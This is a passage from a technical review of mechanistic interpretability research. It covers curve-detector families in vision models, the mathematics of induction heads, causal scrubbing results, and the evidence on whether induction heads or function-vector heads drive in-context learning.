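*Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) took a step towards treating the family, rather than the single feature, as the unit of analysis. The method runs the network on 32 rotated and mirrored versions of each image, and learns features that predict the activations for all 32 from the upright image alone. Each feature therefore includes a record of how it changes under rotation. This record repeats every 180 degrees for a line detector and every 360 for a curve detector, as expected from the symmetry of the two shapes. The features also clustered more clearly than those of an ordinary autoencoder, into groups that largely match the families people had identified by eye. Part of that advantage comes from the similarity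 measure, which allowed one feature to be rotated before it was compared with another.

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, went further and recovered the whole loop as one feature. Nick Cammarata, who led the original curve articles, is among the authors. Their method groups directions into blocks and, in its ideal form, charges for the number of active blocks:

L = ½‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active blocks).

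An active block can use all its directions without further penalty, so splitting the loop of curve orientations into pieces has no benefit. In InceptionV1, one 16-dimensional block stayed active for curves at every orientation, and the position within the block gave the angle.

Fel and colleagues then asked what shape the loop has. They wrote the block's output m, as a function of the curve's angle θ, as a sum of waves:

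m(θ) = Σ (a_ω cos ωθ + b_ω sin ωθ), for ω = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

A plain circle would need only the first wave, ω = 1. That wave accounted for 59% of the variance, while ω = 2, which repeats every 180 degrees, accounted for 18%, and ω = 3 for 12%. To check that the extra waves weren't noise, a control experiment kept the first wave of the block's input and replaced the rest with random variation of equal strength. The second and third waves then accounted for only 0.04% each.

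The extra waves are real, but they are another description of the tuning that the curve team measured in 2020, so they are less of a discovery than they may seem. A ring of detectors with bell-shaped responses produces them automatically, because a bump narrower than a cosine can't be built from one cosine.

Fel and colleagues call the many separate curve features of a sparse autoencoder an artefact of the method, not a property of the network. That seems right for the autoencoder's features but is less convincing for the neurons, since InceptionV1 applies its ReLU to each neuron separately and the next layer has a separate weight for each. Establishing whether the network uses the loop as a unit would require an intervention, such as moving the activations along the loop and checking whether later neurons respond as if the curve had rotated. Fel and colleagues ran experiments of that kind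 on an image generator, but their analysis of InceptionV1 is purely statistical.

### Curves in other vision models

The best new evidence for universality comes from vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes 6,600 hand-labelled features from sparse autoencoders trained on every layer of three such models. The researchers found curve detectors in the second layer of one model, which was trained with supervision. When they repeated the tuning test from *Curve Detectors*, each feature responded to a particular angle, and together the features covered the circle.

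Finding curve detectors in a transformer is a stronger result than finding them in another convolutional network would have been, because the architecture is so different. The detectors are features in the residual stream, and in blind ratings people found such features easier to interpret than raw neurons at every layer. A search for curve neurons in the transformer might have missed them.

The architecture also affects the features. Unlike a convolutional network, it divides the image into patches, and one first-layer feature detects an L-shaped corner when it lies within one patch but not when the same corner straddles several.

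There is also some evidence from biology, though it is weak, as the curve team acknowledged. *Curve Detectors* mentions an experiment on a neuron in area V4 of a macaque's visual cortex, in which a process similar to feature visualization produced a circular shape with lines sticking outwards, much like the combing in artificial networks.

In vision, the claim that features recur has held up well for curves, but the claim that circuits recur has not had a comparable test. A vision transformer has no fixed grid of weights between neighbouring positions, so the arcs of positive weights that build curves in InceptionV1 can't reappear there in the same form. Olah's remark that different networks learn the same weights could therefore be true only among convolutional networks. We also can't infer much about later layers from curves.

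### The four claims in 2026

- Causality is upheld. The drawn curves and the hand-written weights support it without help from feature visualization.
- Generality is qualified, as it was in 2020. Gorton's drawings again covered many radii, but neither Gorton nor Fel and colleagues retested colour and texture or looked into why barely visible changes of shape can move a neuron so much.
- Purity is largely untested. A sparse autoencoder could settle much of it by listing every feature that uses 3b:379. Gorton did this for a double-curve neuron but published no such breakdown for the ten curve detectors.
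- Family is upheld for the layer but qualified for the ten neurons, which leave gaps.

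## How an induction head works

Chris Olah, who noticed the curve detectors in 2018, later found induction heads in a small language model. An induction head continues repeated patterns. After "Mr Dursley … Mr", for example, it raises the probability of "Dursley". Elhage, Nanda and colleagues explained how this works in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Like the curve team, they worked out the computation from the weights, but they studied only transformers with at most two layers and no MLP layers. They called the lack of MLP layers a major weakness, since these hold about two thirds of an ordinary transformer's parameters.

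### Where a head looks and what it copies

Write x_i for the residual stream at position i. An attention head multiplies this vector by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The head compares the query at the current position with the key at each position so far, and the dot product of the two is an attention score:

score(i, j) = (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j) = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j, where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K.

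A softmax then turns the scores into attention weights A_ij, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total, so that the weights add up to 1. The head uses them to mix the values, and a fourth matrix, W_O, writes the mixture back into the stream:

output(i) = Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j, where W_OV = W_O W_V.

The query-key (QK) matrix determines which tokens the head attends to, and the output-value (OV) matrix determines what it copies from them. Each is the product of two weight matrices. Programmers never multiply these products out, because that would be very slow, but the products are easier to interpret than the four separate matrices. Researchers can also study them one at a time. If they record the attention weights and hold them fixed, the output of an attention-only model becomes a linear function of its input tokens.

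### Why one layer is not enough

Let t_i stand for the token at position i, W_E for the matrix that turns tokens into starting vectors, and W_U for the one that turns final vectors into logits. A model with a single attention layer then computes

logits(i) = W_U W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij W_U W^h_OV W_E t_j,

where h runs over the heads. The first term depends only on the current token, so it can learn pair statistics, such as that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Each head adds terms that involve one earlier token, the current token and a possible next token. Elhage and colleagues call these skip-trigrams. In "keep … in mind", for example, a head at "in" attends to "keep" and raises "mind".

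Because the head uses separate matrices for attention and output, it makes characteristic mistakes. Suppose the same head handles "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The QK matrix links "keep" with "in" and "at", and the OV matrix links "keep" with "mind" and "bay". Neither matrix links all three words, so the head also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in the weights of their models.

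Skip-trigrams are a slight simplification, since the softmax makes the attention on one token depend on the other tokens in the context. But a one-layer model still can't do induction in general, because the key at "Dursley" contains nothing about the word before it. In "Mr Dursley met Potter. Mr" and "Mr Potter met Dursley. Mr", the same tokens precede the final "Mr", in a different order. A one-layer head can favour the nearer or the farther name, or the one that more often follows "Mr" in the training data, but it can't pick a name because it followed "Mr" in this text.

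Experiments on artificial data are consistent with this. *Attention with Markov* reports that, on sequences in which each token depends only on the previous one, transformers with two or more layers consistently form induction heads, which use the sequence itself to estimate how likely each token is to follow another. One-layer models learn a fixed table of transitions, but often get stuck at an earlier stage where their predictions reflect only how common each token is.

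### Two heads in sequence

In a two-layer model, a head in the first layer can prepare information for a head in the second. As an example, we use the text "Mr Dursley met Mr" and treat each word as one token, though "Dursley" is actually three ("D", "urs" and "ley"). At each position, the stream holds six numbers, three for the current token and three that start at zero. Mr is (1, 0, 0), Dursley is (0, 1, 0) and met is (0, 0, 1).

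The first-layer head is a previous-token head. It attends one position back and copies the token there into the three empty slots. The position of "Dursley" now holds "Dursley" in its first half and "Mr" in its second.

The induction head in the second layer builds its query from the first half of the stream and its keys from the second half. Let W_Q also multiply by 4, so that the final "Mr" has the query (4, 0, 0). Taking the dot product with each key gives these scores:

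| Position | Token | First half | Second half (key) | Score | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mr | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.017 |
| 2 | Dursley | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 4 | 0.948 |
| 3 | met | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.017 |
| 4 | Mr | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0.017 |

The attention on "Dursley" is e⁴/(e⁴ + 3), or 54.6/57.6. If the OV matrix copies the first half of the stream, and the whole path to the logits multiplies it by 5, the head adds 4.74 to the logit of "Dursley", 0.17 to that of "Mr" and 0.09 to that of "met". Without the previous-token head, every key is zero, so the attention is 0.25 everywhere and the head adds most to "Mr" because "Mr" occurs twice.

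The calculation doesn't depend on what "Mr" and "Dursley" mean, or on how often they appear together in the training data. Elhage and colleagues tested this by giving their model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, unlike anything it had trained on, and the heads still attended to the right places. In real heads, unlike in the example, different tokens can't all have perpendicular keys, because heads in the toy models typically have only 64 dimensions in which to match about 50,000 tokens.

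Two heads compose when the later one reads what the earlier one wrote. *Induction*, a teaching chapter (Demidov and Goswami, 2024), distinguishes Q-, K- and V-composition by whether the later head reads the earlier output through W_Q, W_K or W_V. Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends, and V-composition changes what it moves. Induction heads use K-composition. Someone who looked only at the induction head's attention pattern would see it find "Dursley" but would miss the earlier head that makes this possible.

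In Elhage and colleagues' two-layer model, the induction heads rely on K-composition with a previous-token head, and two of them also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens. Elhage and colleagues first reported that K-composition with the previous-token head was the only significant composition in the model, but they later found a bug in the code behind that result. Fixing the bug did not change the importance of the previous-token head.

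### The eigenvalue test for copying

Multiplying out one head's path from input tokens to logits, W_U W_OV W_E, gives a table with around 2.5 billion entries, too many for anyone to read. To check whether a head copies, Elhage and colleagues summarised the table by its eigenvalues. A vector v is an eigenvector of a matrix M, with eigenvalue λ, if

M v = λ v.

Here the eigenvector v is a weighted combination of tokens. If its eigenvalue λ is positive, attending to that combination raises the logits of the same combination, which is roughly what copying means. A random matrix should have as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many complex ones. In a one-layer model with 12 heads, 10 had strongly positive eigenvalues.

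The test isn't proof. Take a made-up vocabulary of two tokens and the matrix

M = [−1, 2; −3, 4],

with rows separated by the semicolon. Its eigenvalues are 1 and 2, both positive, yet the first diagonal entry is −1, so attending to the first token lowers that token's own logit. The eigenvalues sum to the diagonal, so positive ones guarantee copying only on average.

An induction head needs two such matrices. Its OV path must copy tokens, and the path that runs through the previous-token head into the key must match each token with itself. All the induction heads scored near the maximum on both. Elhage and colleagues had picked these heads for their strong K-composition, but that did not make the result circular. Strong composition could just as well have had negative eigenvalues, and the test of the OV path was independent of the selection.

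### Causal scrubbing

Positive eigenvalues show that the weights contain the mechanism, but not how much of the heads' behaviour it explains. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) offered a stricter test. A hypothesis about a network implies that some activations don't matter for a behaviour, or matter only through some property of the input. The experimenter replaces all these activations at once with activations from other inputs, chosen at random from the inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform as well as before. Redwood Research preferred this to ablating with zeros or averages because resampling keeps the values a component normally produces and removes only their connection to the current input.

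*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* applies causal scrubbing to a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer, two of them induction heads. The researchers measured the model's loss on web text, which is the average negative log-probability it gave the true next token. They used only positions where the current token was one after which induction tends to help. The loss was 0.160 normally and 0.213 when the two induction heads received an unrelated text. The heads therefore reduced the loss by 0.053, and the researchers scored each hypothesis by how much of that reduction remained after scrubbing.

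In the simple account, the head's values come straight from the token at each position, its queries come straight from the current token, and its keys come only from the previous-token head. Testing these three claims separately recovered 90%, 51% and 79% of the difference, respectively. Testing them together recovered 35%, which leaves the loss at about 0.194.

The researchers then relaxed the account step by step:

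- Many first-layer heads attend partly to the current token, which alters its vector in a predictable way. Letting the induction heads use the average effect of these heads raised the score to 62%.
- Letting queries and keys depend on the last three tokens raised it to 76%. After "D" and "urs", for instance, both tokens can be matched against the earlier "Dursley", and a double match is better evidence than a single one.
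- Three first-layer heads attend to every earlier copy of the current token. In the first layer all copies have the same content, so this works much like attending to the current token itself. Building that into the queries gave 86%.
- The previous-token head sometimes looks elsewhere. It tends to skip back over an apostrophe, from "ve" to "I", and after "a" it attends two tokens back. Allowing for a few such cases gave 89%.

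The most important parts of the original mechanism held up, but the simple account, in which one head passes one token to another, is a poor explanation of what determines where the heads attend. When the Redwood researchers asked some of the people behind the original induction-head work to guess the simple account's score, the guesses were roughly right.

It is harder to say whether 35% is bad or 89% is good. A few months later, Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's inventors, commented on the Redwood Research post that he no longer knew what such numbers meant. He still thought scores this low were a reason to treat the explanations as only partly correct, and the results helped persuade the team to give up interpretability research. The method can also miss errors. If two properties always occur together in the data, it can't tell which one a component detects.

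Work on larger models especially supports the second refinement. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) distinguishes induction heads that specialise in matching long prefixes from those that match short ones. Saanum (2025) found that when a token has had several successors, some induction heads in the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B favour the latest and others the first, and that some also take account of what came before the repeated token.

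### From a mechanism to a behaviour

By the time of the scrubbing experiments, "induction head" already had a second definition. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, wanted to study much larger models, in which MLP layers make the weights far harder to analyse. They conceded that the earlier paper had been vague about what counted as an induction head, and defined one by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must pass two tests:

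- Prefix matching: it attends to earlier tokens that came just after a copy of the current token or of recent tokens.
- Copying: its output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

This definition let researchers look for induction heads in models of any size, and so argue that they drive in-context learning in general. But a head can pass both tests without the two-head circuit. The essay *Some common confusion about induction heads* criticizes the common practice of explaining the circuit from the first paper and then attributing the second paper's results to it, as if someone had traced the mechanism in large models.

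The behavioural tests also give little evidence of what a head does with ordinary text. Random tokens remove grammar, meaning and everything else a head might use, so a head with a more complicated job may fall back on induction. Olsson and colleagues found heads that pass the tests and also match words with their translations. In GPT-2 small, heads with two different roles in the indirect-object circuit score in the top tenth on both tests. The tests can also miss heads. *Some common confusion about induction heads* reports heads in the same model that depend heavily on distant context but score low.

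More recent tools recover some of the mechanism in large models. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention by interactions between features on the query side and features on the key side. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach on Claude Haiku 3.5 and finds that induction heads in early layers often copy literally, while those in middle layers match more loosely, for example across languages or between "aunt" and "uncle".

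One of these heads matches rhymes. At the end of "gleam", it attends to the line break after an earlier "dream". The main feature on the query side is an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and on the key side it is a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV matrix then copies the line break, as in literal induction. The QK matrix still does the matching and the OV matrix the copying, but this head matches sounds instead of tokens. A score based on repeated tokens tends to miss such heads, and identifying what this one matched required a dictionary of ten million features.

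### How the head forms in training

Neither half of the circuit seems useful without the other, so it isn't obvious how training finds both. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied this in a simplified setting in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. The model sees a list of items, each followed by its label, then sees one of the items again and must give its label. When they trained a standard two-layer transformer with one head per layer on this task, its weights had a simple structure. The first layer attended to the previous position, the second matched the item that the first had retrieved, and the output layer produced the label.

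For the theory, they changed the architecture so that each layer's output is appended to the stream instead of added to it. If each item is a vector of D numbers, this model has 28D² weights, or about 115,000 when D is 64. They proved that training from all-zero weights moves the weights within only 19 dimensions, whatever the value of D. The proof uses a symmetry in the data, which look the same after any rotation of the item vectors. The average gradient therefore can't favour any direction. It can only scale whole blocks of weights up or down, and 19 numbers describe all the blocks that can grow.

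In Muşat and colleagues' experiments, only three of the 19 numbers ended up large. The first makes each label attend to the item before it, the second makes the final item attend to the label whose retrieved item matches it, and the third passes that label to the output. In the "Mr Dursley" example, the matching strength of 4 and the output strength of 5 correspond to the second and third numbers. The loss dropped as the three numbers grew. When the researchers fixed the other 16 at zero, the head formed in nearly the same way and slightly sooner.

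They also proved that when only those three numbers can change, the numbers always emerge in the same order, and the time until the head forms grows with the square of the context length. For long enough contexts, doubling the length therefore makes the head take about four times as long to form.

These proofs assume that all weights start at zero, that every training step uses the average over all possible data, and that the data have no preferred directions. Natural language violates the last assumption badly, because some words are more common than others and some have similar meanings. An experiment by Singh and colleagues, which Demidov and Goswami summarise, relies less on these assumptions. They trained transformers to label handwritten characters from examples in the input, fixed chosen parts of the computation during training, and observed how this shifted the sudden drop in loss.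 They identified three parts that have to form: attending to the previous token and copying it forward, matching queries to keys, and copying the label to the output. These correspond closely to the three numbers in the theory.

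## Whether induction heads explain in-context learning, 2022 to 2026

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads perform most of the in-context learning in large transformers, but called their evidence "preliminary and indirect". Literal copying can't explain something like translation, so the hypothesis also covers approximate copying. If A* was followed by B* earlier in the text, a head raises the probability of B after A, as long as A resembles A* and B resembles B*. Much of the later dispute comes from researchers using "in-context learning" to mean two different things.

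### Two measures of in-context learning

"In-context learning" can mean few-shot learning, where the prompt contains some solved examples of a task and researchers score the model's accuracy on a new case. For example, after "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the model should answer "Cairo". In the other sense of the term, the model reads ordinary text with no particular task, and researchers measure how much better it predicts later tokens than earlier ones.

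Olsson and colleagues used the second meaning because it doesn't depend on a choice of tasks, and they acknowledged that it doesn't isolate any specific ability. Their text subtracts the two losses in both orders. Putting the earlier token first makes a larger number mean more learning from context:

loss gap = average loss at token 50 − average loss at token 500.

Losses are in nats, the units of the natural logarithm, so a gap of 0.4 nats means that a model typically gives the true token about 1.5 times (e^0.4) as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

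### The six arguments of 2022

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers, ranging from one-layer models without MLP layers to a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters. They saved copies of each model during training and ran more than 50,000 ablations of individual attention heads.

Olsson and colleagues' first argument is about timing. The loss gap is below 0.15 nats early in training, rises to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stays there. Induction heads form in the same window. They called this a phase change, by analogy with melting ice. It appears as a bump in the overall loss curve, even though that curve averages over so many tokens that most new abilities leave no visible mark. One-layer models, which can't form induction heads, don't go through the change.

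The predictions that changed were also those that induction heads would be expected to change. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, a model got much better at predicting the final "leys" in a repeated "The Dursleys". It got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", where an induction head would wrongly predict "Dursley" because that name had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

Two things can happen together because a third causes both, so Olsson and colleagues also tried to move the phase change. They altered the architecture so that each key mixes in the key from the position before:

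new k_j = σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_{j−1}.

Here k_j is the ordinary key at position j, and σ(α) is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. With these "smeared keys", the key at "Dursley" in "Mr Dursley … Mr" contains part of the key for "Mr", so an induction head can work without a previous-token head in an earlier layer. One-layer models with smeared keys did go through the phase change, and two-layer models went through it sooner than usual. The experiment shows that making induction easier is enough to produce the jump in the loss gap, but it leaves open whether larger models also use context in other ways.

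The third and strongest argument comes from ablation. Olsson and colleagues ran a model and stored all its attention patterns. They then ran it again with one head's output set to zero and the stored patterns forced on the other heads, so that the ablation could change what later heads copied but not where they attended. In small attention-only models, almost all of the loss gap came from induction heads. Removing most other heads widened the gap. Olsson and colleagues suggested that some tokens can be predicted both in the usual way and by copying, so copying contributes more when the usual way is damaged.

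"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" includes no ablations for the full-scale models, where the compute needed for a complete set grows faster than model size. Even in small models with MLP layers, the results are harder to interpret because removing a head also affects the neurons that receive its output.

For larger models, "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" offered examples. One head in the 13-billion-parameter model passed both tests for an induction head and also handled an invented classification task. Each line of the prompt paired a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit, followed by a number for the combination, such as "April frog: 0" and "blue pear: 3". At the colon, the head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right type, often skipping lines that shared a word but had the wrong combination. Evenly spread attention would put about 25% there,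 because the four types were equally common.

The last two arguments extend what was known about small models. A head that finds similar cases in the context and copies what came next is a kind of nearest-neighbour method. Such methods improve with more data, so the known mechanism should lower the loss at later tokens, which have more context before them. The same mechanism could work on more abstract features if earlier layers supplied them. Since every measurement changed in the same way in small and large models, the simplest explanation was that both used the same mechanism.

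### How strong the evidence was

Olsson and colleagues rated their evidence for two claims, that induction heads contribute to in-context learning and that they account for most of it. For small attention-only models, they rated the evidence for both claims strong and causal. For small models with MLP layers, they rated it strong and causal for the first claim but only medium for the second. For large models, they rated it medium for both claims. That evidence was correlational, with some mechanistic support for the first claim.

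They also listed ways in which the timing argument could mislead. They had only about 15 saved copies of each large model, so events that happened at different times could seem simultaneous. The phase change might be the point at which a model learns to combine heads in different layers, which would make induction and many other mechanisms possible at once. And a constant loss gap after the change doesn't mean that the mechanism behind it stays constant. They therefore thought the case for induction heads was stronger at the phase change than at the end of training.

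"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also reported that, after the phase change, the gap between early-token and late-token loss was about the same in every model, whether it had two layers or 13 billion parameters. Larger models predict all tokens better, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, so it cancels out when one loss is subtracted from the other. Few-shot ability grows with model size, so a measure that is about the same for small and large models is unlikely to track it.

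### Looking for the heads elsewhere

Other researchers easily found induction heads, and the existence of heads with this behaviour is no longer in doubt. Tom Lieberum, then a master's student, found them in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo and published the result as a comment on the original paper. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that in eight small open models the best head scores between 0.87 and 0.98 for prefix matching, compared with about 0.01 for a random head. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) reports them in SpiritLM, a model that handles both speech and text, where half of the 50 heads that best match prefixes in speech are also among the best 50 for text.

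It is less clear how much any one induction head matters. In *Reading Without a Reader*, zeroing the best head significantly reduced the ability to complete copied sequences in three of the models, but the effect was weak in the GPT-2 family. Removing the MLP layer at the same depth did at least as much damage. Other heads can make up for a missing one, so a weak effect doesn't prove that the head contributed nothing.

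### Removing induction heads from larger models

The best evidence that induction heads matter for few-shot learning comes from Crosbie and Shutova's *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024). They tested Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B with the kind of experiment that was missing in 2022, and measured accuracy instead of the loss gap.

Crosbie and Shutova tested Llama-3-8B on a task in which four-letter strings are labelled "Foo" if they repeat, like "Q A Q A", and "Bar" if they are random. With ten examples in the prompt, the model labelled 91.3% of new strings correctly, where guessing gives about 50%. They then took the 1% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, about ten out of 1,024, and replaced their outputs with averages. Accuracy fell to 59.7%, compared with 85.9% when they did the same to random heads in the same layers.

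Ordinary language tasks gave similar results. Crosbie and Shutova measured how much ten examples improved accuracy over none. When Llama-3-8B had to judge whether sentences were subjective, removing the top 1% of induction heads eliminated 63.8% of that improvement, while removing random heads eliminated 11.8%. Hate-speech detection was an exception. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* also found that removing prefix-matching heads from SpiritLM reduced few-shot performance substantially, while removing random heads reduced it only slightly.

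To check that the heads' effect came from their attention pattern, Crosbie and Shutova kept the heads but stopped tokens from attending to whatever had followed similar tokens earlier. On the repeated-letter task, blocking this pattern in the top 1% of heads lowered Llama-3-8B's score to 65.3%, nearly as low as removing the heads did. In InternLM2-20B, blocking the pattern usually hurt performance more than removing the heads did.

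They warned that an experiment of this kind can't show that induction heads are the only mechanism. It also can't separate induction from anything else the same heads do.

### Function-vector heads

In 2023, two groups, led by Eric Todd and Roee Hendel, found another mechanism for few-shot learning. Some of the model's activations compactly represent the task in the prompt, such as giving a country's capital. Adding this representation, called a function vector, to the model's activations makes the model do the task even on a prompt without useful examples. A small set of attention heads produces the vector.

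Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared these heads with induction heads in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. To find function-vector heads, they took a head's average output over normal prompts for a task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed the task, and substituted the average output for what the head produced:

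function-vector score = p(right answer with the substitution) − p(right answer without it).

A high score means that the head's output is enough to restore some of the missing information about the task.

The top 2% of heads by function-vector score and the top 2% by induction score had almost no heads in common, and in seven of the models they had none. But the scores were correlated, and in most models the heads in one group ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other score. Removing induction heads could therefore harm a model by also removing part of the function-vector mechanism. To control for this, Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads while sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads, and vice versa. They scored the heads on 26 tasks and tested the models with heads removed on 19 others.

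With this control, removing induction heads from models above a billion parameters hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still hurt it badly. The two kinds of head mattered about equally in the smallest model, but the difference between them grew with model size. The loss gap, by contrast, depended more on induction heads in models above 345 million parameters, though this difference became less clear as the models grew.

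Yin and Steinhardt attributed much of the disagreement with earlier work to the choice of measure. That explains the conflict with Olsson and colleagues well, but not the one with Crosbie and Shutova, who also measured few-shot accuracy and used larger models. The most likely reasons for that conflict are the overlap between heads and the choice of tasks.

The control also has a weakness, because sparing a head that does both jobs doesn't show which job was useful. The reverse experiment is more convincing, since few-shot accuracy collapsed even with the best induction heads intact. The heads removed in that experiment also ranked fairly high for induction, but most heads hardly match prefixes at all, so a head can rank high with a modest score.

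In the Pythia models, whose developers released checkpoints from throughout training, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the function-vector heads had first behaved like induction heads and then lost that behaviour. Yin and Steinhardt never saw a head change in the other direction. They suggested that induction might be a simple mechanism from which training builds a better one. They also considered that these heads might do several things at once, which would lower their induction scores as other functions took up more of their attention. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when the induction heads appeared, so induction may well contribute more to it early in training than at the end.

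### Copying words and following rules

It is hard to see how induction heads could translate if they copy one token at a time, because "potatoes" may be two tokens in English and its French equivalent several more. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a second group of heads, which copy whole words. They looked for heads whose output, when patched into a prompt without the word, raised the probability of the word's *second* token. A head that promotes "ax", the second token of "waxwing", before the model has produced the "w" is probably copying the whole word.

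Feucht and colleagues called these concept induction heads and called the ordinary kind token induction heads. Llama-2-7B splits "windowpane" into "window", "p" and "ane". When the model is about to repeat the word, the token induction heads attend to "window", while the concept induction heads attend to "ane", where the model has processed the whole word.

Ablating the two groups of heads impaired different tasks. Without its top token heads, Llama-2-7B could no longer copy strings of random tokens, but it could still translate lists of words and give synonyms. It did badly at translation and synonyms without its top concept heads, but could still copy random tokens. The model could copy lists of English words after either ablation, since either group of heads can do this. Results were similar for two other models and less clear for Pythia-6.9B.

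With 32 token induction heads removed, Llama-2-7B began to paraphrase passages it had been copying exactly, and Llama-3-8B rewrote a Python loop as a list comprehension. The claim that induction heads copy literally therefore holds up well. They appear to be indispensable for copying meaningless sequences, but models have another way to reproduce the content of meaningful text.

Concept heads and function-vector heads have different roles, at least in translation, where concept heads carry the meaning of the word and function-vector heads carry the task to perform on it. Their scores are still weakly correlated, and the same head ranks first for both in the two Llama models. Feucht and colleagues took the output of the concept heads from a prompt that translates a word from Spanish to Italian, and put it into a prompt that translates a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then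 gave the Spanish prompt's word in Chinese. Swapping the output of function-vector heads between two translation prompts changed the language of the answer but not its meaning.

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied a task in which a model can copy only a pattern from the examples. Llama3-70B sees two triples of random tokens that both follow the rule ABA or both follow ABB, and must complete a third triple of new tokens by the same rule. It succeeds 95% of the time.

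Yang and colleagues found three groups of heads that work in sequence. Early heads mark each token with its role, so that the last token of an ABA triple counts as an "A" whatever the token is. Symbolic induction heads, in the middle layers, attend to the ends of the earlier triples and predict which role comes next. Later heads then find the token that plays this role in the current triple. To separate roles from tokens, the researchers patched activations between prompts in which the same token played different roles.

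The middle step is induction over roles instead of tokens, which sounds much like the approximate copying that Olsson and colleagues had in mind. But they had proposed that the heads that copy literal tokens also do the abstract work, and here different heads do it. Across the model, symbolic-induction scores correlated at only 0.13 with prefix-matching scores, but at 0.82 with function-vector scores. The 0.82 may overstate the match, because Yang and colleagues computed both of these scores on the same ABA and ABB task. The broad idea that models complete patterns by analogy is better supported than the claim about which heads do it.

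Where these heads attend also weakens one argument for ordinary induction heads. Symbolic induction heads, like function-vector heads, attend mostly to the last item of each example, which in a labelling task is the label. Crosbie and Shutova blocked the heads they studied from attending to a set of tokens, including the labels, at the final colon. Blocking that attention would disable a function-vector head just as it would an induction head.

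### Training a model not to copy

All these ablations act on finished models, so they can't show whether a model needs induction heads in order to *acquire* other abilities. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, intervened in training instead. Their method, HAPAX, takes its name from the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text. It leaves a token out of the training loss whenever the same pair of tokens has already occurred in the context. Position j drops out if, for some earlier position i,

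(x_{i−1}, x_i) = (x_{j−1}, x_j).

In "Mr Dursley met Mr Dursley", training does not reward the model for predicting the second "Dursley", so there is much less pressure to learn induction. The rule removed 31.7% of the 41.7 billion training tokens, which is also a measure of how repetitive ordinary text is.

HAPAX greatly reduced copying but did not eliminate it. After 5,000 training steps, an ordinary model with a billion parameters could continue a repeated random sequence with 93.7% accuracy, compared with 13.3% for the HAPAX model. A control model that ignored the same number of randomly chosen tokens reached 93.5%, so learning from fewer tokens did not cause the drop. Prefix-matching scores rose sharply to above 80% in 12 of the ordinary model's 128 heads, while only one head in the HAPAX model passed 80%, and it did so gradually.

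Şahin and colleagues then tested both models on 34 few-shot tasks that ask for something new, such as a capital city or a translation. The ordinary model averaged 20.6% and the HAPAX model 19.5%. Some of these tasks have few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples by chance. When the researchers kept the right answer out of the examples, the ordinary model fell to 15.1% and the HAPAX model scored 22.1%. The shift was largest on three tasks about whole sentences, where the ordinary model dropped from 39.2% to 4.7%, which suggests that much of what had looked like learning a task was copying an answer.

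Crosbie and Shutova's classification tasks allow the same shortcut, since the examples contain every possible label. The model still has to match some patterns to choose the right label, but the last step is to copy it. This may be why induction heads mattered so much in these experiments and so little in Yin and Steinhardt's. Current evidence suggests that induction heads help with few-shot tasks when the answer is already in the prompt, but don't account for most few-shot ability in large models.

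The HAPAX results also count against a strong version of the stepping-stone idea. Function-vector heads still developed and mattered, and when the right answers were kept out of the examples, the two models began to solve the new-answer tasks at about the same time. A weaker version is still possible because some induction remained. The accuracies are low, and the main comparison uses one run of each model, although two further runs and a pair of larger models, with 2.8 billion parameters each, showed similar trends.

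The abrupt formation of induction heads in ordinary training is as well supported as it was in 2022, but its significance has changed. It now seems to mark the point when a model learns to exploit repetition, not when in-context learning in general begins. Repetition is so common in text that learning to exploit it shifts the whole loss curve.

### What the loss gap measures

Şahin and colleagues also recomputed the loss gap using only texts in which copying could predict neither the 50th nor the 500th token. The ordinary model's sudden jump disappeared, and the HAPAX model did at least as well. On ordinary text, the HAPAX model's gap got worse during training. This may be partly because the model actively avoided copying, since six of its ten best prefix-matching heads lowered the probability of the token they attended to. Even so, the standard loss gap seems to measure mainly the benefit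 of copying, so induction heads probably account for a large share of it.

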